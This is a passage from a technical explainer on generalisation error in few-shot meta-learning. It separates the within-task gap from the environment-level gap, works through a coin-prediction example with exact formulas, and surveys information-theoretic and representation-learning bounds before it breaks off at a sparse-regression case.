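# Two sources of generalisation error in few-shot learning: too few tasks and too few examples per task

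## Tasks, learners and the two generalisation gaps

Few-shot learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how to learn a new task from only a few labelled examples. For example, a phone's owner might mark ten pictures in a photo album, some of a newborn niece and some of other people, and the software should then find the niece in the rest of the album. Ten pictures are far too few to train an image classifier from scratch. But the software's makers may have labelled pictures of many other people, which they can use to prepare a training procedure that needs very little data to recognise a new face. Researchers call this preparation meta-learning, or learning to learn.

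Meta-learning differs from what *Learning with Limited Samples* (Chen, Jose and colleagues, 2022) calls joint learning, which pools the data from all tasks and fits a single shared model. Meta-learning keeps each task's data apart and fits a separate model to each task, so the tasks share only the fitting procedure.

The makers can easily compute how well their procedure does on the people in the collection. That number is probably too optimistic, both because the collection covers only some people and because it holds only some pictures of each.

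### The task environment

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first printed in 2000) set out the formal model that most later theory uses. In this model, a task is a probability distribution over labelled examples. For example, the task "Is this Mary?" is a distribution over images paired with a yes or a no. A task environment is a distribution over tasks. A face-recognition environment puts nearly all its weight on tasks that involve telling one face from the others, and a handwriting environment puts nearly all its weight on tasks that involve telling one character from the others.

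We draw N tasks independently from the environment, then draw m labelled examples independently from each task. The data form a grid with N rows and m columns. Using the same m for every task simplifies the mathematics. The guarantees depend on the new task coming from the same environment as the old ones, so training on tasks with adult faces gives no guarantee for a task with newborns' faces.

Two algorithms learn from the grid. The base learner takes the m examples of one task and outputs a model, W. It has an adjustable setting, U, which could be a starting point for training, a prior over models or a way of representing images. The meta-learner takes all N data sets and outputs U. Either algorithm may be random, so the theory represents each as a probability distribution over outputs given the data.

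Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, give a compact example called biased regularisation. The base learner outputs the vector w that minimises

(average loss of w on the m examples) + (λ/2)·‖w − U‖²

The first term favours a good fit to the data, and the second penalises distance from U, with the constant λ > 0 setting the strength of the penalty. If the best models for the tasks lie close to a common centre, a new task can be learned from few examples when U is near that centre, so the meta-learner tries to find the centre.

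### The gap for a single task

The problem with training scores arises even with one task and no meta-learner. Suppose a model's loss on a picture is 1 if it makes a mistake and 0 otherwise. The model's true loss is its expected loss on a new picture, and its training loss is its average loss on the m pictures it was trained on. The generalisation gap is the true loss minus the training loss.

If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training loss will be slightly above its expected loss on some samples and slightly below it on others, and the gap averages to exactly zero over repeated samples. The training loss tends to be too low when the learner picks the model because it fits the data.

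Suppose there are 1,000 useless candidate models. Each is wrong on half of all pictures, and their mistakes are unrelated. The learner has m = 10 labelled pictures and picks the candidate with the fewest mistakes. Each candidate has a 1/1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so there is about a 62 per cent chance that at least one does. On average, the winner's training loss is about 0.04. Its true loss is still 0.5, and the whole gap of 0.46 comes from selection.

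### Four losses and two routes

With many tasks, any loss can be classified by whether the meta-learner observed the task and whether the base learner trained on the examples. *Evaluated CMI Bounds for Meta Learning* (Hellström and Durisi, 2022) combines these two distinctions to define four losses. The numbers in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Loss on the examples used to fit W | Loss on fresh examples |
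|---|---|---|
| **Observed tasks** | Meta-training loss (say 0.10) | Test loss on observed tasks (say 0.22) |
| **New task** | Training loss on a new task (say 0.14) | New-task loss (say 0.27) |

The meta-learner can compute the meta-training loss, but the loss of interest is the new-task loss, in the diagonally opposite cell. For the new-task loss, the base learner first trains on m examples of the new task, using U, and is then tested on fresh ones. Moving from the meta-training loss to the new-task loss changes two things at once, and the total gap of 0.17 combines their effects. The other two cells are auxiliary losses that let the analysis change one thing at a time.

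One route goes down and then across. Moving from the meta-training loss (0.10) to the training loss on a new task (0.14) changes the tasks and leaves everything else alone, so this step measures the environment-level gap, 0.04. Moving on to the new-task loss (0.27) changes the examples within the new task, and so measures the within-task gap, 0.13. Chen and colleagues write the total gap as the sum of these two differences:

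- within-task gap = new-task loss − training loss on a new task
- environment-level gap = training loss on a new task − meta-training loss

The other route goes across first, from 0.10 to 0.22, which gives a within-task gap of 0.12 measured on the observed tasks. It then goes from 0.22 to 0.27, which gives an environment-level gap of 0.05 measured on fresh examples. Both routes add up to 0.17 but divide it differently, so the size of each gap depends on the choice of auxiliary loss.

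In the first division, the within-task gap is measured on a new task, where U is independent of the task's examples, so the gap comes only from fitting W to them. In the second, it is measured on an observed task, where the meta-learner has already used the same examples to choose U. Those examples then affect W both directly and through U, which makes the second division harder to analyse. Hellström and Durisi use the first division in their two-step bound, and they say this choice lets them separate the complexity of the shared part from that of the task-specific part.

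A two-step bound limits the absolute size of each step and adds the two limits. This is always valid but can be loose, because it ignores the partial cancellation between steps of opposite sign. A single-step bound limits the whole gap directly, without an auxiliary loss.

The table describes joint training, in which each task's m examples are used both to fit W and to score it. Jose and Simeone give the example of Reptile, a method that learns a starting point for training. Many other methods, including the widely used MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), use split training instead. They divide each task's data into a support set, which the base learner uses to fit W, and a query set, which is held out to score W. Chen and colleagues motivate the split by noting that joint training minimises the loss on the same examples twice, first over W and then over U. Under split training, the query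 score is an unbiased estimate of the fitted model's true loss for any fixed U, so the within-task term disappears from Jose and Simeone's bound. However, the split leaves fewer examples for fitting W.

### Why choosing U opens a gap between tasks

Write r(u, Z) for the training loss that the base learner reaches on a task's data set Z when its setting is u. The meta-training loss of u is the average of r(u, Z) over the N observed data sets. The training loss on a new task is the expected value of r(u, Z) for one freshly drawn data set. If u is fixed in advance, the N terms are independent draws with exactly that expected value, so the environment-level gap averages to zero, even for N = 1. (The within-task gap survives, because W still depends on the examples.)

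A meta-learner does not fix U in advance but uses the N data sets to choose a U that scores well on them. The problem with the thousand useless models therefore recurs at the level of tasks. Suppose settings A and B each lead to a training loss of 0.2 on half of all tasks and 0.4 on the other half, and whether a task suits A is independent of whether it suits B. Either setting has an expected training loss of 0.3 on a new task. The meta-learner picks whichever has the lower average loss on its N tasks. The chosen setting's loss on those tasks averages 0.25 with N = 1, 0.273 with N = 4 and 0.294 with N = 100. The gap between this average and 0.3 shrinks from 0.05 to 0.006, roughly as 1/√N, and is never exactly zero.

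A meta-learner that adjusts millions of numbers, rather than two settings, has far more chances to find a combination of values that happens to suit its N tasks. Chen and colleagues describe a case from experiments on three-dimensional objects, where each task concerns one object and the base learner must predict how far the object in an image has turned from a reference pose. If the training objects are few and similar, the meta-learner may find a single model that gives the right angle for all of them without adapting to any task's examples. The meta-training loss is then low, but the base learner fails to adapt to a sufficiently different object, so the new-task loss is high. The model would probably still do well on new images of the training objects, since it has learned their reference poses, so almost all of the failure falls under the environment-level gap.

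Chen and colleagues list task similarity as a third influence on the total gap. It has no term of its own in the decomposition but acts through the spread of r(u, Z). The more the tasks differ, the more the scores vary from task to task, and the more easily a choice of u can score well by luck. Some of that spread remains even if all tasks are identical, because each data set holds only m examples. The environment-level gap on this route therefore also includes a little of the noise from small samples.

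### Three ways to handle the dependence

All bounds on these gaps have to deal with the fact that the output depends on the data.

The oldest approach proves a bound for every possible output at once, so the bound holds however the learner chooses. For the thousand candidates, one limits the probability that a single fixed candidate's training loss is much lower than its expected loss, then multiplies by 1,000. With losses between 0 and 1, this calculation shows that about 500 examples are enough for all thousand training losses to be at most 0.1 below their expected values, with probability 95 per cent. Infinite families need a measure of richness in place of the number 1,000, and Baxter proved bounds of this kind for N tasks with m examples each. The same idea works with whole tasks as the observations. *Learning to Infer* (2026) covers the space of settings with a finite net of points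 and obtains a bound of order 1/N, up to factors for complexity and confidence. This bound shrinks faster than the 1/√N of the two-setting example, but it requires the random variation in a setting's excess loss to shrink as the excess loss shrinks.

A uniform bound can be very loose for a learner that uses only a small part of its hypothesis space. Stability bounds depend on the algorithm instead. If replacing one training example barely changes the loss of the resulting model, the training loss cannot be far below the loss on new data. In meta-learning, the argument applies at two levels, and *Is Meta-Learning Out?* (2025) states a bound with one stability constant for the base learner and another for the meta-learner. For the meta-learner, stability means that replacing a task's entire data set barely changes the loss.

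The third approach measures how much the output reveals about the data. It needs three definitions.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. Draw an outcome from P, take the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q, and average:

KL(P‖Q) = average under P of ln(P/Q)

The KL divergence from P to Q is measured in nats when computed with the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P allows outcomes that Q rules out. The order of the distributions matters. For a biased coin that lands heads nine times in ten and a fair coin, the divergence is 0.37 nats from the biased coin to the fair one and 0.51 nats from the fair coin to the biased one. PAC-Bayes bounds use KL divergence to compare the learner's distribution over models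 with a distribution fixed before the learner sees the data.

The mutual information I(A;B) is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of A and B and the distribution they would have if they were independent with the same marginal distributions. If a learner's output does not depend on its data, the mutual information between the two is zero. If the learner picks one of 1,000 candidates, the mutual information is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, however many examples it is trained on.

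The sub-Gaussian condition keeps rare, enormous losses from ruining the averages. A random quantity X is σ²-sub-Gaussian if, for every real number λ,

ln E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ λ²σ²/2

Here E denotes the expected value. The condition means that the probability of a large deviation of X from its mean is no greater than the bound for a normal distribution with variance σ². Any quantity between a and b meets the condition with σ² = (b − a)²/4, so a loss between 0 and 1 has σ² = 1/4. Squared error with normally distributed noise does not meet it. Meta-learning needs the condition to hold both for the loss on one example and for the average training loss of a whole task. Jose and Simeone point out that meeting it for one example does not in general imply meeting it for the task average, though a bounded loss guarantees both.

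These pieces fit together in a result by Xu and Raginsky for a single task, which Jose and Simeone take as their starting point. If Z is the data set of m examples and the loss is σ²-sub-Gaussian for every model, then

|average generalisation gap| ≤ √(2σ² · I(W;Z)/m)

For the thousand useless models, the right-hand side is at most √(2 · ¼ · 6.9/10), about 0.59, against a true gap of 0.46. The bound is loose but fairly close, and with m = 1,000 the same formula gives 0.06. It is hard to use in real problems because the mutual information depends on the unknown data distribution, so nobody can calculate it directly from the training set.

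### Small gaps, small losses and the meaning of "on average"

A learner can have a small generalisation gap and still perform badly. Software that answers "not the niece" to every picture has gaps that average to zero, but it never finds her. Baxter notes that, for a single task, a bound on the deviation makes the training loss a trustworthy estimate of the true loss, but whether the true loss is low depends on whether the learner's space of models contains a good one. A learner can also have a larger gap and be better. One with a meta-training loss of zero and a new-task loss of 0.05 is preferable to that software, even though its gap is larger.

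Some theory therefore analyses the loss directly. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) bounds the excess loss on a new task, which is the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. The method chooses a representation that keeps the required model simple on even the hardest observed task. With k examples from the new task, the excess loss falls roughly as a power of k, and the exponent approaches its ideal value as m grows, provided N is large enough for the observed tasks to cover the environment. The paper does not establish which concrete families of representations satisfy one of the theorem's conditions, so for now the result shows what could happen in principle.

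The new-task loss is an average over tasks, so it can be low even when the loss on some tasks is very high. Baxter bounds the proportion of such tasks using Markov's inequality, which says that a non-negative quantity can rarely be much larger than its mean. If the new-task loss is 0.05, at most one task in ten can have an expected loss of 0.5 or more.

An average bound, such as the mutual information bound above, limits the mean gap over imaginary repetitions of the whole experiment, with new tasks and new examples each time. Positive and negative gaps can cancel. If half of all runs had a gap of +0.2 and the other half −0.2, the average gap would be zero even though every run was off by 0.2. Under a high-probability bound, the gap stays below a stated size in at least a fraction 1 − δ of all draws of the data. The calculation with 500 examples gave a bound of this kind for δ = 0.05. This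 is closer to what the makers of the photo album need, since they have one collection and will run the experiment once. Hellström and Durisi prove bounds of both kinds. Their high-probability bounds have extra terms under the square root that grow with the logarithm of 1/δ.

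## A coin predictor in which both gaps can be calculated

Jose and Simeone give an example simple enough that both gaps have exact formulas. Each task is a coin that lands heads with probability μ, and μ differs from coin to coin. One labelled example is one toss, with Z = 1 for heads and Z = 0 for tails. After m tosses of a coin, the base learner outputs a number W as its prediction for the next toss, and the loss is (W − Z)². The best possible prediction is μ, which has an expected loss of μ(1 − μ) rather than zero because the next toss is still random.

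The base learner does not know μ, so it mixes two guesses:

W = αD + (1 − α)U

Here D is the share of heads in the coin's m tosses, U is the setting from the meta-learner, and α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. If U = 0.5, α = 0.5 and a coin lands heads in four of five tosses, the prediction is 0.65. D is noisy when there are few tosses, and U pulls the prediction towards a value that suits the typical coin.

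This is biased regularisation in one dimension, with α = 2/(2 + λ), so a penalty strength of λ = 2 gives α = 0.5.

Two numbers describe the task environment. V is the variance of μ across coins, and e is the mean of μ(1 − μ), which is the loss of a predictor that knows every coin's μ. In the running example, μ is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, so V = 0.04 and e = 0.21.

### Deriving the gaps under joint training

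Under joint training, the same m tosses serve to compute D and to score W. The average loss on one coin's tosses is

(W − D)² + D(1 − D) = (1 − α)²(U − D)² + D(1 − D)

The term D(1 − D) does not depend on U, so the meta-learner only has to minimise the average of (U − D)² over the N observed coins. It does this by setting U to the average of the N values of D.

The environment-level gap is the difference between the training loss on a new coin and that on the observed coins. The term D(1 − D) has the same expected value in both, so it cancels, leaving only the squared distance between U and D.

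The variance of D is V + e/m, since D varies both because coins differ and because a coin's tosses are random. Call this variance S. For a new coin, D and U are independent. U is an average of N values and has variance S/N, so the expected squared distance is S + S/N. For the observed coins it is only S − S/N, because U sits at the centre of their D values. The difference is 2S/N, which gives

environment-level gap = 2(1 − α)²(V + e/m)/N

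For the within-task gap, fix a new coin and write the loss as W² − 2WZ + Z². The expected values of W² and Z² are the same whether Z is a fresh toss or one that the base learner used, so only the middle term matters. W is independent of a fresh toss but rises with the tosses that went into D. The gap is therefore twice the covariance of W and D for that coin, where covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. U contributes nothing, because it is independent of the new coin's tosses. The covariance is α times the variance of D for that coin, or αμ(1 − μ)/m. Averaging over coins gives

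within-task gap = 2αe/m

The same steps give the new-task loss itself:

new-task loss = e + α²e/m + (1 − α)²(V + S/N)

The term e is unavoidable. The rest comes from noise in the new coin's tosses, from the distance between the new coin and the typical one, and from error in U.

### What more coins and more tosses do

The table shows three cases with α = 0.5.

| N | m | Environment-level gap | Within-task gap | Meta-training loss | New-task loss |
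|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.0041 | 0.042 | 0.1865 | 0.2326 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.0002 | 0.2188 | 0.2211 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.00004 | 0.042 | 0.1885 | 0.2305 |

With ten coins and five tosses each, the within-task gap is about ten times the environment-level gap. Collecting 990 more coins nearly removes the environment-level gap, but the total gap falls only from 0.046 to 0.042. With ten coins and 1,000 tosses each, most of the gap is at the environment level.

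The second row somewhat overstates the benefit of extra tosses, because m applies to the new coin as well as to the observed ones, and in few-shot learning data are scarce for the new task. If the meta-learner had 1,000 tosses of each observed coin but the base learner still had only five of the new one, the new-task loss would be 0.2315, barely below the 0.2326 in the first row.

The environment-level gap comes from both differences between coins and noise in the tosses. In the first row, S = 0.082, of which 0.040 comes from the coins and 0.042 from the tosses. The toss noise contributes because the meta-learner fits it as if it were information about the typical coin.

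The other auxiliary loss from the previous section, the test loss on observed tasks, divides the total of 0.0461 very differently. The within-task gap on observed coins is 2(e/m)(α + (1 − α)/N), or 0.0462, because each coin's tosses affect W through U as well as through D. That leaves an environment-level gap of −0.0001, so the predictor does very slightly worse on fresh tosses of the observed coins than on a new coin. Using the observed coins to set U moves it closer to them, but the noise in their tosses also enters the prediction twice, through U and D. With these values, the noise has a slightly larger effect.

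### When extra tosses close the environment-level gap

As m grows with α fixed at 0.5, the environment-level gap falls towards a limit of 2(1 − α)²V/N, which is 0.002 with ten coins. The other division of the total gap has the same limit, so the limit does not depend on the choice of auxiliary loss.

The reason is that the base learner keeps using U after U has stopped being useful. After a million tosses of a coin with μ = 0.7, D is almost exactly 0.7, but if U = 0.5, the base learner still predicts 0.6. Its predictions for every coin therefore still depend on which ten coins the meta-learner observed. The new-task loss also stops falling at 0.221, whereas the loss of a predictor that used only D would approach 0.21.

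The weight can also grow with the data, as α = m/(m + 5). This has the same effect as adding five imaginary tosses with average U to the m real ones. With m = 5, α is 0.5 as before. With m = 1,000, α is 0.995 and the environment-level gap for ten coins drops to 0.0000002. For large m, this gap shrinks as 1/m².

The within-task gap at m = 1,000 doubles from 0.0002 to 0.0004, because W now follows the tosses more closely. But the total gap is still about a fifth of its value with α = 0.5, and the new-task loss is 0.2102. The number 5 is close to the best choice for these coins, because with many observed coins the new-task loss is lowest at α = m/(m + e/V), and e/V is 5.25.

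So unless all coins have the same μ, the environment-level gap fades as m grows only if the influence of U on the prediction fades too. In biased regularisation, λ therefore has to shrink as m grows. A constant λ = 2 keeps α at 0.5 for every m, while λ = 10/m gives α = m/(m + 5).

### A smaller gap with a larger loss

Setting α = 0 removes the within-task gap, because the base learner then ignores the new coin's tosses and always predicts U. With N = 1,000 and m = 5, the total gap is 0.00016, about 250 times smaller than with α = 0.5, but the new-task loss rises from 0.2305 to 0.2501.

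The opposite extreme, α = 1, is no better. The base learner then ignores U, so the environment-level gap is zero, but the within-task gap is 0.084 and the new-task loss is 0.252. Mixing the five tosses with the average coin helps because the tosses alone are too noisy and the average alone is too crude.

The problem with α = 0 is clearer in a more extreme environment, where half the coins have two heads and half have two tails, so V = 0.25 and e = 0. With α = 1, one toss of the new coin is enough to predict it perfectly. With α = 0 and 1,000 observed coins, the total gap is 0.0005, but the new-task loss is about 0.25.

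### Split training

Under split training, the base learner computes D from m_support tosses, and the meta-learner scores W on another m_query tosses of the same coin. Write D_support and D_query for the two shares of heads. For each coin, let

A = D_query − αD_support

The prediction would match the query average if (1 − α)U equalled A. The query loss is ((1 − α)U − A)² + D_query(1 − D_query), so the meta-learner sets (1 − α)U to the average of A over the N coins. The argument from joint training then applies with A in place of D, so the environment-level gap is twice the variance of A, divided by N.

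Both parts of A come from the same coin. Given μ, the mean of A is (1 − α)μ, which contributes (1 − α)²V to its variance. The toss noise adds e/m_query and α²e/m_support. Since the within-task gap is zero under split training, the total gap is

(2/N)[(1 − α)²V + e(1/m_query + α²/m_support)]

Jose and Simeone print 1 + α² where the formula above has (1 − α)². Their version would be right if the support and query tosses came from two unrelated coins. The case of two-headed and two-tailed coins with N = 1 and α = 0.5 shows that it is wrong here. The meta-training loss is zero. On a new coin, the loss is 0.25 if the coin differs from the old one and zero if it matches, so the average gap is 0.125. The formula above gives this value, but the printed one gives 0.625. Their joint-training formula also omits (1 − α)² from the environment-level term. Without that factor, the formula would give a gap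 at α = 1, even though U has no effect on the prediction there.

Splitting makes the gap smaller but can make the predictor worse. Take ten coins with ten tosses each, and α = 0.5:

| | Total gap | New-task loss |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training, all 10 tosses | 0.0241 | 0.2268 |
| Split training, 5 support and 5 query tosses | 0.0125 | 0.2368 |

About half of the difference in loss is because the base learner fits the new coin with only five tosses. If it used all ten with the U from split training, the loss would be 0.2315. The rest is because U is noisier.

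The query noise has no factor (1 − α)² in the formula because the meta-learner can compensate for a small weight 1 − α by choosing a large U. Jose and Simeone note that U can lie anywhere from −α/(1 − α) to 1/(1 − α), well outside the range of a probability. Letting α approach 1 therefore does not close the gap if the query set stays small. Even with unlimited support tosses, 2e/(N·m_query) would remain. The gap closes only if the product (1 − α)U stops varying with the choice of coins and tosses.

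### How close the bounds come

Jose and Simeone plot their general mutual information bounds against the exact losses in two versions of the example. The split version has 12 kinds of coin, α = 0.15, 15 support tosses and 5 query tosses, and the number of observed coins varies. The joint version has nine kinds of coin, α = 0.55 and five observed coins, and the number of tosses varies. One bound uses the information that U carries about all N data sets together, and the other uses the information it carries about each data set separately. In the split version, the separate bound is tighter and, like the gap itself, shrinks as N grows. In the joint version, it better reflects the effect of more tosses.

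The first bound is loose for the coins with μ = 0.3 or 0.7. With N = 10, m = 5 and α = 0.5, U carries about 2.9 nats of information about the data, and the environment-level part of the bound is 0.38, while the true gap is 0.0041. Adding the within-task part brings the bound to about 0.7, three times the new-task loss.

With m = 1,000, the total gap falls to 0.0022, but the bound is still about 0.6. The environment-level part of the bound rises to 0.60 because U averages more tosses and can take more distinct values. The meta-learner is deterministic, so the information equals the entropy of U, which measures how unpredictable U is and grows with the number of values. But much of this extra information concerns fine details of U that hardly affect the loss.

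Taking data sets one at a time reduces the environment-level part at m = 5 to about 0.16, still far above 0.0041. A version of the example with normally distributed data helps to explain why. For that version, Jose and Simeone (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of the Impact of Task Similarity on Meta-Learning*, calculate that U carries ½·ln(N/(N − 1)) nats, or roughly 1/(2N), about one task's data when the tasks are known. The bound takes a square root, so it shrinks as 1/√N, more slowly than the true gap, which shrinks as 1/N.

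That version also shows that an exact calculation and a general bound can require different loss functions. The derivation of the two gaps holds for plain squared error with any data of finite variance, if V is the variance of the task means and e is the average variance within a task. But squared error with normal data fails the sub-Gaussian condition, so Jose and Simeone cap the loss at a constant. The cap makes their bound valid, but the true gap then has no closed formula.

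Rezazadeh, Jose and colleagues (2020), in *Conditional Mutual Information-Based Generalization Bound for Meta Learning*, apply a newer kind of bound to the coin problem. They use joint training, ten kinds of coin with unequal frequencies, α = 0.5 and five tosses per coin. As N varies, their bound predicts the new-task loss more accurately than either older bound. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Meta-Learning Generalization* (2025) derives a single-step bound with a still better rate.

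All these calculations average over new coins, which can hide large errors on particular ones. Suppose μ is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance, α is 0.5, and both N and m are unlimited. U is then 0.7, and the base learner predicts 0.6 for the first kind of coin and 0.8 for the second. Their losses are 0.26 and 0.10, and the meta-training loss is 0.18. The gap is therefore +0.08 for the first kind and −0.08 for the second, which averages to zero. In their paper on task similarity, Jose and Simeone take the absolute value of the gap for each choice of training tasks and new task, then average. For these coins, that measure stays at 0.08 however much data the meta-learner collects.

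## A shared representation: bounds that hold for every output

In the coin predictor, the tasks share a single number, U. In many few-shot systems, the shared U is instead a feature map h, which turns a raw input such as a photograph into k numbers. A face recogniser, for instance, may use most of a neural network to compute facial features and refit only the last layer for each person. The meta-learner picks h from a family H, and the base learner picks a simple predictor f from a family F. The base learner's output W is the combination f∘h, which applies f to the features. F is usually small, since a linear rule on k features has only about k adjustable numbers, however large the photographs are.

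The bounds in this section hold for every h in H at once, so they depend on how rich H and F are.

### Counting feature maps

Because H is usually infinite, Baxter measures richness by counting how many members of a family differ noticeably. A finite set of reference points covers the family if every member lies within ε of one of them. The size of the smallest such set is the covering number, and its largest value over all data distributions is the family's capacity. For a single number between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, five reference points are enough (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9). For p such numbers the count is 5^p, so the logarithm of the capacity grows in proportion to the number of adjustable weights.

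Baxter needs two capacities. The first, C₁, concerns whole tasks, and treats two feature maps as close if the best predictors on top of them reach nearly the same loss on most tasks. The second, C₂, concerns examples, and counts combinations of one h with N predictors, one per observed task. For losses between 0 and 1, the conditions are

N ≥ (256/ε²) · ln(8C₁/δ)

m ≥ (256/(Nε²)) · ln(8C₂/δ)

with both N and m at least 64/ε², and with both capacities computed at the finer scale ε/32. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H has an expected loss on a new task at most ε above its meta-training loss.

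"Expected loss" here assumes the best f for each new task, chosen with full knowledge of that task. A real base learner must find f from examples. A separate theorem covers this step, and the number of examples the theorem requires grows with the logarithm of the capacity of the predictors available on top of the chosen h. Without a chosen h, the learner would have to search every f on top of every h.

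The bound has two steps, both of which use an auxiliary loss. This is the lowest true loss that h allows on each observed task, averaged over the N tasks. The condition on m keeps the meta-training loss close to the auxiliary loss, and the condition on N keeps the auxiliary loss close to its expected value for a new task.

For a neural feature map with p weights and k output features, and ignoring ε and δ, the conditions become a number of tasks N of order p and a number of examples per task m of order k + p/N. The total number of examples, Nm, is then of order kN + p, which is the number of adjustable values in the whole network. The tasks share the examples needed to learn h, so each task needs fewer as N grows. With p = 10,000 and k = 10, k + p/N is 10,010 for one task, 110 for a hundred tasks and 11 for ten thousand.

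The theorem's constants are too large for it to be useful on real few-shot data. With ε = 0.1 it requires at least 6,400 tasks and 6,400 examples of each, even for a tiny family. Baxter reports much better results in practice. In an experiment with Bartlett, features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 unseen ones, although the feature map had several hundred thousand parameters. He could not prove that order p tasks are ever necessary, and he suspects that the condition on N is loose because it ignores the size of F.

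He did prove a lower bound on m. For yes-or-no tasks and networks of hard-threshold units, any algorithm with fewer than order (k + p/N)/ε² examples per task will fail on some collection of N tasks. This matches the upper bound up to a logarithmic factor. But failing here means doing badly on the N observed tasks, and a meta-learner that only needs to find a good h can use fewer examples per task, as a later result in this section shows.

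### Two rates for two questions

Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, replaced covering numbers with Gaussian complexity, which measures how closely the functions in a family can match random noise. This removes a logarithmic factor from Baxter's rates and gives small explicit constants. Write C(H) and C(F) for the complexities of the two families. Apart from constants and a confidence term of order √(ln(1/δ)/N), the result is

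new-task loss − best achievable loss ≲ √(C(H)/N) + √(C(F)/m)

The best achievable loss is that of the best single h with the best f for each task.

The first term does not contain m, so under this bound a million examples per training task are no more useful for choosing h than ten. Maurer and colleagues explain this with an extreme environment in which each task produces the same labelled example every time. A second example from such a task adds nothing, so N tasks are equivalent to N examples of one ordinary learning problem. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin note in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) that the 1/√N rate cannot be improved in this framework.

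Maurer and colleagues also prove that sharing can beat learning each task alone. In their example, inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and each task separates them by a flat boundary through the centre. The directions perpendicular to these boundaries all lie in one unknown k-dimensional subspace. A learner that studies one task alone, and has no preferred direction, must make many mistakes when m is below d. With d = 1,000 and m = 100, its error is at least 0.28 with probability 95 per cent. Once N is much larger than k²d, the shared learner's bound depends on k/m, so sharing does better when k is far below m and m is far below d. The bound is uninformative for few-shot data, however. With k = 2, m = 10 and unlimited tasks, it exceeds 1, the largest possible error.

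Tripuraneni and colleagues were dissatisfied with the missing m. Many successful systems learn their features from a few training tasks with a great many examples each, which the first bound cannot explain. Their own bound, with m_new for the number of examples of the new task and with logarithmic factors left out, is

excess loss ≲ (1/ν) · √((C(H) + N·C(F))/(Nm)) + √(C(F)/m_new)

If ν is a constant and m_new = m, this is of order √(C(H)/(Nm) + C(F)/m). All Nm examples now help determine h.

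The number ν measures task diversity. The training data provide information about h only through the predictors that the training tasks need. Suppose the true h computes two features, hairline and eye shape, and hairline alone is enough to solve every training task. A map that computes hairline correctly but has an arbitrary second feature will fit the training data just as well, then fail on a new person whom only eye shape distinguishes. Adding more pictures of the people in the training tasks will not fix this.

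To define ν, take any candidate map h′ and, for each task, the loss of the best predictor on h′ minus the loss of the true predictor on the true map. The average of this excess over the training tasks is one measure of how bad h′ is. Its largest value over all new tasks of interest is another. The training tasks are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every h′ in H,

worst excess on a new task ≤ (average excess on the training tasks)/ν + ε

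With linear predictors, each task is a vector of k weights. Up to a constant, ν is the mean squared weight of the training tasks along the direction where that mean is smallest. It is zero in the hairline example. It is also zero whenever N is smaller than k, because fewer than k vectors cannot span k dimensions. If the weight vectors have length 1, this smallest mean is at most 1/k.

The two rates bound different quantities, although Hellström and Durisi, who recover the second from an information bound, describe it as an improvement on the first. Maurer and colleagues bound the average loss of h on random tasks from the environment that supplied the training tasks. Their term √(C(H)/N) accounts for the risk that the N training tasks are an unrepresentative sample. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume no environment. They take the training tasks as given, assume that these cover the features,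 and bound the loss on every new task in a stated class. Their bound needs no term for an unrepresentative set of tasks because the diversity condition rules it out. If the tasks do come from an environment, one must still show that N draws are likely to give an adequate ν.

The bounds also depend heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that H contains the true map and F contains the true predictors. The second is that all tasks share one distribution of inputs. The tasks with a single repeated example violate the second assumption unless they all have the same input. The coins violate the first, since no single U suits coins with different μ. With a fixed α, their environment-level gap never closed, however large m became.

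Diversity is also hard to guarantee outside the linear case. In one of Tripuraneni and colleagues' examples, h projects the input onto a line and f is any increasing curve that is not too steep. They can guarantee only that ν is at least 1/N, so the bound may get worse as N grows, although the class of new tasks it covers also grows. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies a similar condition to transformers that learn from their prompts, and warns that unlimited examples from a few tasks may help little with a new one.

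### The same budget, spent two ways

For linear features, both papers give C(H) = k²d and C(F) = k. With d = 100 inputs and k = 2 features, C(H) = 400 and C(F) = 2. The table uses these values and ν = 0.5, the best possible value for two features. The new task also has m examples. The table omits constants and logarithms, so its entries are for comparison, not guaranteed losses.

| N | m | Random tasks: √(C(H)/N) + √(C(F)/m) | Diverse tasks: [√(C(H)/(Nm)) + √(C(F)/m)]/ν + √(C(F)/m) |
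|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | 2.07 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 400 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The last two rows both use four times as many training examples as the second row. Under the first formula, a developer should use the extra examples to add new tasks, whereas the second formula favours more examples of the old tasks. The advice depends on whether the developer already knows that the old tasks cover the features.

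The second formula is also very sensitive to that coverage. If 95 per cent of the tasks rely on one feature and 5 per cent on the other, ν drops to 0.05 and the entry in the second row rises from 0.23 to about 1.7. For logistic regression, the case behind these numbers, the theorem also requires m to be at least of order d, so the training tasks cannot be few-shot, though the new task can be. Once h is accurate, the new task's term is √(k/m_new), compared with √(d/m_new) if the task were learned alone, so the new task needs about a fiftieth as many examples.

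### A case where tasks and examples trade one for one

The upper and lower bounds match in one kind of regression problem. In *The Sample Complexity of Meta Sparse Regression*, Wang and Honorio (2020) consider tasks where the goal is to predict a number from d inputs, of which only k matter. All tasks use the same k inputs, so the shared representation is a list of those k inputs. Each task has its own coefficients, which vary around a common average.

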